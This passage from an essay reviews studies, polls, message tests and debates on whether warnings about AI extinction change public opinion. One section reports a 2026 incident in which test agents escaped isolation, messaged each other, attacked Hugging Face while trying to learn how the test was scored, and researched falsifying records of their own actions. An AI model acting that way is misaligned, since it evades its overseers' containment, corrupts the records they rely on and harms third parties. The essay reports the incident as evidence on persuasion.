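The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction hypothesis were true, the figures in the other three rows should be negative, but five of the six are positive.

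The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just failed the stricter test. Study 3 had more participants and found a small rise, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as Study 2's therefore looks unlikely, though a small one is possible. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so it is also conceivable that Britons react differently.

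The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not stop people worrying about other dangers. Critics might reply that their concern was institutions. A regulator has a fixed number of staff and a newspaper has one front page, so either may neglect one danger for another even if the public doesn't. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open how funding, expertise and regulatory attention respond. This also limits what advocates can claim when they cite the study in their defence.

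The headlines changed people's beliefs, but participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

### Arguments and counterarguments

Participants in these experiments read messages that nobody contradicted, but a campaigner's audience will also hear from AI companies and sceptical experts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, describes four informal polls from 2024 that suggest how much this could matter in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate.

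At first AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about once in 80 times. In the main poll, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

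The evidence that the arguments persuade people on their own is weaker than the evidence that they backfire when shown with counterarguments. In the main poll, roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The arguments may have had almost no effect even without counterarguments. AI Impacts also ran the polls one after another instead of randomly choosing who saw counterarguments, so some other difference between the rounds may have contributed to the change in results.

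One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. This casts some doubt on judging messages by asking people how convincing they are. The rankings are very rough, with about 45 readers per argument, but real arguments about extinction should still rank well above one about music.

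The argument from expert opinion did worst, although British parliamentarians had responded well to a warning signed by experts. A commenter on the post offered the plausible explanation that many participants would have learned from the argument that experts were less worried than they were. It gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate of the chance of extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. If that explanation is right, a campaigner who quotes a frightening number should first find out the audience's own estimate.

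People also gave substantially lower estimates of the chance of extinction when AI Impacts offered buttons with ranges such as "less than 1%" than when they could type a number or use a slider. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. Many people probably have no settled view and make up a number when asked. If so, a shift of a percentage point or two means little.

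### Surveys without a control group

The largest shifts come from studies with the weakest designs. *Paper Summary*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to make the public aware of existential risks, describes a 2023 study by Alexia Georgiadis. In ten surveys of 50 people each, American and Dutch participants saw a news article or video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

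That is five times the rise in the main AI Impacts poll, but all 500 people saw a warning, so there was no comparison group. Suppose another 500 people had watched an unrelated video and their average had risen from 13.5% to 15.5%, because answering the first question had made them think harder about the second. The warnings would then account for 4.8 points of the rise, not 6.8. If the comparison group's average had risen to 20.3%, the warnings would have had no effect on the average. That is unlikely, but the study can't rule it out.

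Georgiadis also asked participants to list events that might cause human extinction, both before and after they watched a video about AI and extinction. Participants counted as more aware if they placed AI higher on the second list or mentioned it for the first time, and on average 40% did. Someone who has just watched such a video will naturally think of AI, whether or not the video was convincing.

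For both measures, the study sorted people into those whose awareness had risen and those on whom there was "no effect". For the percentages, it counted anyone whose estimate fell as "no effect". By that rule, the AI Impacts polls with counterarguments would have been a modest success, with 7 of 40 people counted as more aware and 33 as unaffected, although three times as many had moved down as up. The average of 20.3% does not have this defect, because it includes the people whose estimates fell.

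Noah Wilson ran a pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk and then said how it had affected them. 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% were more supportive of regulation. Twenty of the participants were friends and family, but they can't explain the result alone, because at least 59 of the other 80 also said they were more concerned.

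The main difficulty is asking people whether a text has changed their minds, because they may not remember what they thought three minutes earlier and the question itself implies that a change is expected. Asking for an estimate before and after can produce very different results. AI Impacts used this method, and 65% of participants in its main poll did not change their answer.

Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so the study can compare them with each other. A story about humanity gradually losing control did best and an explanation of how AI pursues its goals did worst, but the differences were not statistically significant. Wilson nonetheless reported a "medium" effect on concern, based on a Cohen's *f* of 0.228. This statistic measures how much the groups differ from one another, so it can't show how much reading any of the texts raised concern. If all four had raised concern by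 the same large amount, it would have been zero.

An experiment can assign people at random and still lack a control group for the comparison that matters. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes what people believe about it. They gave 718 Americans neutral texts with or without such language and found little or no difference. They also gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms. After they removed people who failed a reading test, this group had 97 readers.

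Those readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and became less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are if there was an effect than if there wasn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for fear that humans will lose control of AI, the measure closest to what advocates warn about.

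These figures compare the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order. If people tend to answer the second set of testing questions more pessimistically, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The 718 people who read neutral texts answered the same two sets, so subtracting their change from that of the Doomsday readers would have removed this effect. The finding about social impact is more reliable because participants answered the same question twice.

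*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm such as a deepfake or a chemical weapon designed by AI. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the size of the problem. Concern rose after every story, perhaps partly because people were asked about it twice. It rose significantly more after the stories about one person, and being asked twice can't explain that difference because it happened in both groups. The most compelling story was a hypothetical one about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. Advocates could therefore try the same approach with future catastrophes, including extinction, which has no past victims to describe.

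### From message to conversation

All these messages were one-way. Other randomised experiments have compared one-way messages with conversations, but on other political issues and with an AI as the persuader. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either read a persuasive message written by an AI or discussed the issue with the AI for about nine minutes. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another, or roughly 10 points of attitude change instead of 7.

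This supports the case for discussion, but a message that reached one and a half times as many people would have the same total effect. A human advocate may also gain less from conversation than an AI system that can produce a relevant fact for every objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the human persuaders were less effective than AI.

### From belief to action

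Most of the randomised evidence on AI risk concerns belief and policy support, two of the six steps from attention to enacted policy. Researchers pay participants to read the messages, so the experiments can't show whether anyone would choose to read them. None of the results above shows that a message made AI a higher political priority for people. On personal action, Roniger found that the frightening and hopeful articles slightly increased people's intentions to look up more information and start a conversation about AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a petition for responsible AI to sign, but their article discusses only the effects on beliefs. Survey experiments can't test whether a message leads to a law.

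Again, the best evidence on action itself comes from other causes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Control groups chatted with the AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, participants had to go to another page and enter their name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 people, September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 people, March 2026).

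Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing, either across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment or across eight strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 points for helping people plan exactly when and how they would act. Eight or 15 data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the fact-based strategy's results suggest that the strategies that change opinions most aren't always the ones that produce the most signatures.

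A likely reason is that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. If AI campaigns work the same way, an organiser can't use Roniger's results to predict which article would draw the most people to a march. A campaign might also get more signatures by giving the many people who already favour a pause something definite to do than by convincing the rest. Signing takes only a minute or two, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to more demanding acts.

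People who take a warning about AI seriously may act to protect themselves instead of trying to change policy. For example, they may learn new skills, which is a sensible response to the risk of losing a job but does nothing to prevent extinction. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a video experiment registered for June 2026, was designed to measure both support for AI regulation and whether people opt in to upskilling.

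### Whether the effects last

A campaign for a law may take years, while most of these surveys ended within the hour. The Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up its participants but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. More recent figures are lower. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. By then, 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen to 5% of its original size and was no longer detectable.

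If the whole 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's study was real and faded at these rates, about 2.7 points would remain after a month and about one point after most of a year. Nobody has shown that beliefs about extinction fade like opinions on other subjects. They might last longer if news about AI keeps reminding people of the warning, or fade faster if reassuring news arrives first.

Repeating a message may not be enough to change people's views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant covertly argued with people about universal basic income over two months, taking the side opposed to their own if they had one, and had little effect. The result may not apply to AI risk campaigns, because campaigners don't hide their purpose and superintelligence is a less familiar subject than basic income. But like campaigners, the assistant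 had to find openings to bring its subject up, whereas people in a paid survey read whatever the researchers put in front of them.

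## Message tests by campaigns and pollsters

Campaigns seldom run experiments to test whether a message changes people's beliefs. More often they show people several messages and ask which is the most convincing. This is cheap and lets them compare many slogans at once. But the messages people find convincing may not be the ones that change their minds, as with AI Impacts' decoy argument about music production. People can also find a message convincing because they already agreed with it.

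### Ranking by best and worst

Advocates often cite a message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation and its partners surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

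They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. That makes 15 × 4 = 60 showings per person, spread over 18 messages, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

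If people picked at random, each message would be picked as best in a quarter of its showings and as worst in another quarter, so it would score zero. A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score 600 / 3,540, or about 0.17. The method prevents people from rating everything 4 out of 5, as they often do on ordinary scales.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

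These scores compare the messages only with each other. Every set produces one best and one worst message, so the 18 scores have to average about zero. They therefore can't show how many of the messages, if any, would persuade people to act, for example by signing a petition.

Results look different when people answer questions one at a time. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans in an earlier survey agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while 26% disagreed. The most common objection, raised by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities were more important. The Seismic paper cites polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, close to the 57% in Seismic's own five-country survey who were concerned about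 jobs. Many people apparently accept the warning about extinction but find other messages more compelling.

The score also doesn't show how much people disagree about a message. A message that people pick as best in 40% of its showings and as worst in another 40% scores zero, and so does one that they pick as best in 5% and as worst in another 5%. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed marchers might do much better with the first message.

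Each theme had three messages, so a single sentence could greatly affect a theme's score. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, in which the speaker called AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Jobs and children did well across several styles of message, so wording is less likely to explain their success. It is harder to tell whether extinction would have ranked higher with a better sentence.

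The survey had no control group and recorded only people's predictions of what would make them act. The researchers' focus groups also give a reason to doubt that jobs would be the best theme for a campaign. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore rank first in the survey but lead more people to retrain than to take political action.

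### Why extinction came last

The Seismic paper gives three psychological reasons for the poor result. People avoid reminders of death and, when reminded of it, cling to their existing views (terror management theory). They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress sound unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives (the self-reference effect). The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI.

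The test's results don't fit the first reason well. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet that theme did better than inequality and mental health. The paper's main example of a story that engaged the public is the suicide of a 16-year-old, after which online searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing.

Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the third reason. When the research organisation Clearer Thinking asked people about AI's effects on their own lives, 36% reported low concern and 35% high concern, but they were more concerned about its effects on society. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports that 79% of Americans worried about AI leaving fewer jobs for young people, compared with 56% who worried that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. In the Seismic test, even people without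 children ranked the messages about children second. People can care about a danger that mostly threatens others, though being able to picture the victim may help.

The paper discusses a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected American opinion about nuclear war. It argues that the subject was not abstract to viewers because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about losing control of AI should become more convincing once something similar has happened. The Seismic survey took place about nine months before such an event.

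### A real incident in place of a warning

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. The report may be wrong on some details because METR relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, but the attack itself is not in doubt.

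Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how people reacted to this story. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show which passages they like. Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and again in mid-August.

In the July script, the case for worrying about catastrophic risks was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies that make the technology, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that warnings about future dangers no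 longer struck people as fearmongering.

The result makes sense because listeners who distrust technology executives can discount everything they say, and some suspect the executives of advertising their products. Listeners can take seriously a break-in that actually happened without trusting the person who warns about it.

The test is still weak evidence about how much the story mattered. Engagious doesn't give the size of the groups, and it didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. The August script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Either change could have made listeners more receptive to what came next.

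A good dial rating may not last, either. For *UK Compass*, a report on British attitudes to AI, people rated five policy messages moment by moment from 0 to 100. Hopeful messages that named nobody responsible and offered no concrete plan did well while people were listening but "collapsed on reflection". The best messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a remedy. The Hugging Face story includes a specific actor and a tangible consequence, and Engagious followed it with a list of proposed regulations.

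The attack is good evidence that AI agents can get around their developers' restrictions and cooperate in ways nobody intended. But the agents were trying to do well on a test, and METR's account does not suggest that they aimed to harm anyone. Concluding that AI could cause human extinction takes further argument about how much more capable AI will become and whether people could still stop it. A campaigner who leaves that argument out may leave people more convinced of the risk than the incident justifies.

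### Videos that win votes

Blue Rose Research pooled survey experiments on more than 1,000 social-media videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and measured how much each video increased support for the Democratic Party. Videos that combined AI with economic populism increased support more than videos on other topics.

In the sample script, the narrator says that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years and that corporations want to keep all the profits. The narrator then promises a new job for anyone who loses one to AI, protected income of up to $250,000, guaranteed health care and secure housing, and says corporations and billionaires will pay for it.

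This is useful to a Democratic candidate, but AI risk advocates can learn little from it because viewers may just have liked the health care. A video could raise support for Democrats without changing anyone's view of AI. It could also convince Republicans that AI safety is a Democratic cause, creating the partisan division Elmore fears.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that supports technological innovation, criticises the whole project in *Polling as Propaganda*. It accuses Blue Rose of offering people false choices, priming them with loaded language, emphasising the most alarming results, and testing a claim about jobs that has no credible basis.

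The complaint about false choices is fair. One question asked whether government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or helping those companies innovate, even if that lets them profit while eliminating jobs. Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, but people who think innovation would also help workers had no answer that matched their view. Blue Rose's own figures show how much wording matters. In one question, 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 39% were pessimistic. In another, which asked about the "future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% were pessimistic.

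ITIF's charge of priming is weaker. It objects to the phrase "rigged for the elite", but Blue Rose asked whether America was rigged in a December 2025 survey and asked about AI and jobs in separate surveys in March 2026. ITIF's most serious point concerns the 75% figure, for which Blue Rose cites no source. Blue Rose's method can identify a claim that wins votes whether or not the claim is true, so it is a clear case of what Alexander calls a symmetric weapon.

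ITIF has its own position to defend. It argues that technology that eliminates some jobs also raises productivity and lowers prices, and that governments should focus on getting displaced workers back into work, which they do badly. It also dismisses Blue Rose's finding that 69% of Americans expect AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, calling it a "science-fiction hypothetical". But several companies are trying to build such systems, so asking the public about them is reasonable.

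### Anonymous quotations and forced choices

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey that showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations about AI from five public figures, without naming them. About 60% of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Fewer agreed with the three optimistic quotations: 38% with OpenAI's Sam Altman on scientific progress, 35% with the White House adviser David Sacks on cutting red tape, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI development a moral obligation. Almost as many, 31%, disagreed with Andreessen.

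People judged the quotations without seeing who said them, but a campaign can't hide who is speaking, and the reaction to Musk, Altman and Amodei suggests that the speaker matters. The quotations also differ in too many ways to show why one did better than another. Moral discernment, for example, is hard to object to, whatever one thinks of AI. None of the five quotations mentions extinction.

In a randomised experiment within the same survey, each person learned that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one of three positions on AI, and said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support by wanting to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Candidates who supported limits on state AI laws lost support among many voters, especially in the six states that the survey examined closely. The institute has campaigned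 against such limits, but the random assignment makes the comparison between positions fairly credible. Toscano and Stone warn that people's statements about how they would vote deserve "a grain of salt".

When asked about each case separately, 70% of voters wanted to hold a company liable if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters thus took a loss of control about as seriously as a harm to a child. This is relevant to the choice between messages about everyday harms and messages about catastrophes, although a power failure is far less severe than extinction.

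When people are asked to choose between policies, their answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June. In the first two choices below, the mandatory standards would explicitly aim to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
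|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A local data centre with safeguards, or a ban on it | 47% | 38% |

A campaigner for a halt could accurately quote the 63%, and an opponent could accurately quote the 21%. Similarly, 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to build it without AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safeguards. The survey also found that 82% of voters thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Some of these people must have preferred standards to a ban, perhaps because they expected the standards to have the same effect. A headline figure for "support for a ban" is therefore of little use unless we know what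 other options people were given.

### Whether to lead with everyday harms

Many people have concluded from such tests that advocates should talk first about jobs and children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes how this could eventually reduce catastrophic risk. In its scenario, a child's suicide angers voters, AI moves up their priorities, and legislators respond with safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against larger dangers. The paper compares this to how concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single environmental agenda. It also acknowledges that legislators might stop at parental controls and content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators much power over anything else.

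Campaigners quoted in Transformer make a similar case. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network, who worries mainly about extinction, says that advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls jobs, surveillance and data centres the "symptoms" and describes the disease as a group of unaccountable billionaires seizing power. That diagnosis could unite a large coalition, but it doesn't quite match the concern of people like Sherman, because a fully accountable public laboratory could also build a superintelligence that nobody can control. Leicht objects that such a coalition would end up dropping existential risk from its demands.

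In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons for advocates to talk about extinction directly instead of campaigning on more familiar problems. He says people notice when advocates argue for something other than what they believe, and frank talk about superintelligence gets a better reception. Laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism also won't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and there may not be time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

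As evidence for the second reason, Soares describes dinners at which people concerned about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorism. A sitting elected official replied that he was much more worried about self-improving AI, which might wipe out humanity and could exist within three years. The anecdote is about a politician who already knew the argument, so it doesn't conflict with Seismic's result about the public.

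Advocates can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. Soares, writing for MIRI, recalls advising the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. Legislators weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of the bill's authors concluded that a slightly milder version might have survived, while Soares thought the veto did not count against the advice. Nobody knows what would have happened to a milder or bolder bill, so this case can't settle the disagreement.

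Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, also worries about candour, though he strongly disagrees that AI may cause extinction. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he respects the honesty of people who sincerely say it may, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. If advocates adopt the messages that do best in such surveys without believing them, they give critics like Ng a good argument.

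That criticism applies much more to omitting extinction than to mentioning it later. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* is about what to say first, and someone sincerely worried about both jobs and extinction isn't deceiving anyone by starting with jobs. Engagious's script began with jobs, children and data centres, went on to the Hugging Face attack, and then openly raised the possibility that AI itself could threaten humanity. A campaign that never mentioned that threat would be harder to defend, especially if it asked people to support a halt for reasons its organisers considered secondary.

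Whether leading with everyday harms works depends on how many of the people it attracts go on to support measures against catastrophic risk. In a hypothetical case, a campaign about jobs attracts 10,000 people and one in five goes on to support those measures, a gain of 2,000 supporters. A campaign about extinction attracts only 3,000 people, but four in five support the measures, a gain of 2,400. The surveys above measure at most how many people a message attracts. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction don't distract people from everyday harms, but campaigners who lead with everyday harms also need to know whether their supporters later become concerned about extinction.

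In its first round, Engagious found that people supported six measures, including federal testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. An advocate who wants only these measures may not need to convince anybody about extinction. But most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred mandatory standards to a ban. To change their minds, advocates of a halt would have to explain why standards might fail to control a superintelligence, which they can't do by talking about jobs.

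## Debates, public events and long discussions measured before and after

The argument for a halt is too long to fit in a slogan, and listeners will want to respond to it. Several groups have asked people to estimate the risk before and after debates or discussions, one of which lasted about an hour and another four months. Hardly any of these studies had a control group.

### An evening at Harvard

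On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, in a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had gathered counterarguments from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting what people want, because they learn from human writing.

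*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an audience's estimates of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development, chosen from seven ranges between "under 5%" and "above 95%". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 of them chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

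The mean rose by about six points, which summarizes the change better than the median's rise from 50% to 70%. People picked ranges, so the median could only move in steps, and a few people crossing the 60% line were enough to move it by 20 points.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
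| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The one person who had heard nothing also moved up. This pattern fits Ruthenis's claim that persuasion works best on people who are new to a subject. But people who had heard a great deal also changed their views, with seven moving up and only one moving down.

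The paper suggests that the experts may have learned more from Kestin's counterarguments. That is possible, but only two experts changed their views. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, both would have gone down a quarter of the time.

Another problem is that the survey asked people only after the event how familiar they had been with the topic beforehand. Someone who found the talk a revelation might well underestimate how much they had known, which would produce some of the same pattern.

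About 180 people attended. The first survey got 129 responses and the second got 113, and 40 people answered only the first. If 23 of those 40 had lowered their estimates and the other 17 had kept theirs, as many people would have moved down as up. There is no particular reason to expect this, but the missing answers could change the result considerably.

Kestin and Soares wrote the paper and were also the event's moderator and speaker, so they assessed their own event. They describe their methods in detail and the polling was anonymous, which makes the numbers fairly trustworthy, but their interpretation deserves more caution. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates of the risk also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people really updated their beliefs. But newcomers, whose confidence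 rose most (by 0.80 points), had just watched a practised speaker answer every objection, which might have made them feel surer whether or not the answers were good.

The event was two-sided in the sense that Kestin raised objections. Nobody on stage had come to argue that Soares was wrong.

### The vote at the Munk Debate

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, put committed opponents on stage. On 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds.

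Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion, which implies that about 64% still agreed, and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners. An early figure of 61% also circulated. The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email.

In a note, Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from a three-point swing. The swing would have been the same if 10% had switched from yes to no and 7% from no to yes, and 17% would have changed their minds.

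The swing could also easily be due to chance. If a different 1,000 people had answered each time, the margin of error on the change would have been about four points. The people who answered an email may also have differed from those who voted in the hall.

Even a perfectly measured swing would be weak evidence of which side had the better arguments, because the scoring favours the side that starts with fewer supporters. If each side won over 9% of the other's supporters, the yes side would lose about six points (9% of 67) and gain about three (9% of 33). The no side would then win by three points, its actual margin, even though both sides had been equally persuasive.

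Shifts also depend on what the audience has already heard. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, one viewer thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but moved towards Bengio anyway, mostly because their points were already familiar. A shift in votes therefore doesn't always show which side listeners thought argued better.

Listeners also mishear things. The post originally reported that Bengio had put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio replied that this figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop, mostly by researchers with little or no exposure to AI safety. If someone who wrote a detailed summary could make this mistake, many people in the hall probably left with wrong numbers too.

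The two events are weak evidence that advocates do well when a moderator questions them and badly when an opponent does, although AI Impacts found something similar when it added counterarguments to its short texts. The Munk Debate took place almost three years before the Harvard event, with a different audience and a yes-or-no question, and it produced close to no change.

More recent debates are even harder to learn from. In the Doom Debates podcast episode *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), Tegmark argued for banning superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but download counts can't show how many people the episode convinced. The podcast's host, Liron Shapira, debated a series of challengers at a conference in Berkeley the following June. *Will AI actually destroy humanity* (Shapira, 2026) explains that the audience voted on when to replace each challenger.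 Those votes measure whether people wanted to hear from somebody else, which they may want even when they agree with the speaker.

### Four months of argument

One evening may be too short to change the mind of someone who has thought about the question. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people discussed AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers online. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate predictions about events up to two years away.

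The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the chance that it would cause extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster's figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

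This is puzzling if the participants learn from each other's evidence. An expert who finds that dozens of excellent forecasters disagree with her should become somewhat less sure, and so should the forecasters. Karger and colleagues think it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody can check their predictions for decades. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

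Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One wrote that good conversations often changed their mind, but that a thread of written comments perhaps never had. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and forgetting the details in the meantime. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

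Scott Alexander raised a different objection in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten. Many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before, and AI was one of about a dozen subjects they had to discuss, so even clever people may have needed more time to absorb the arguments.

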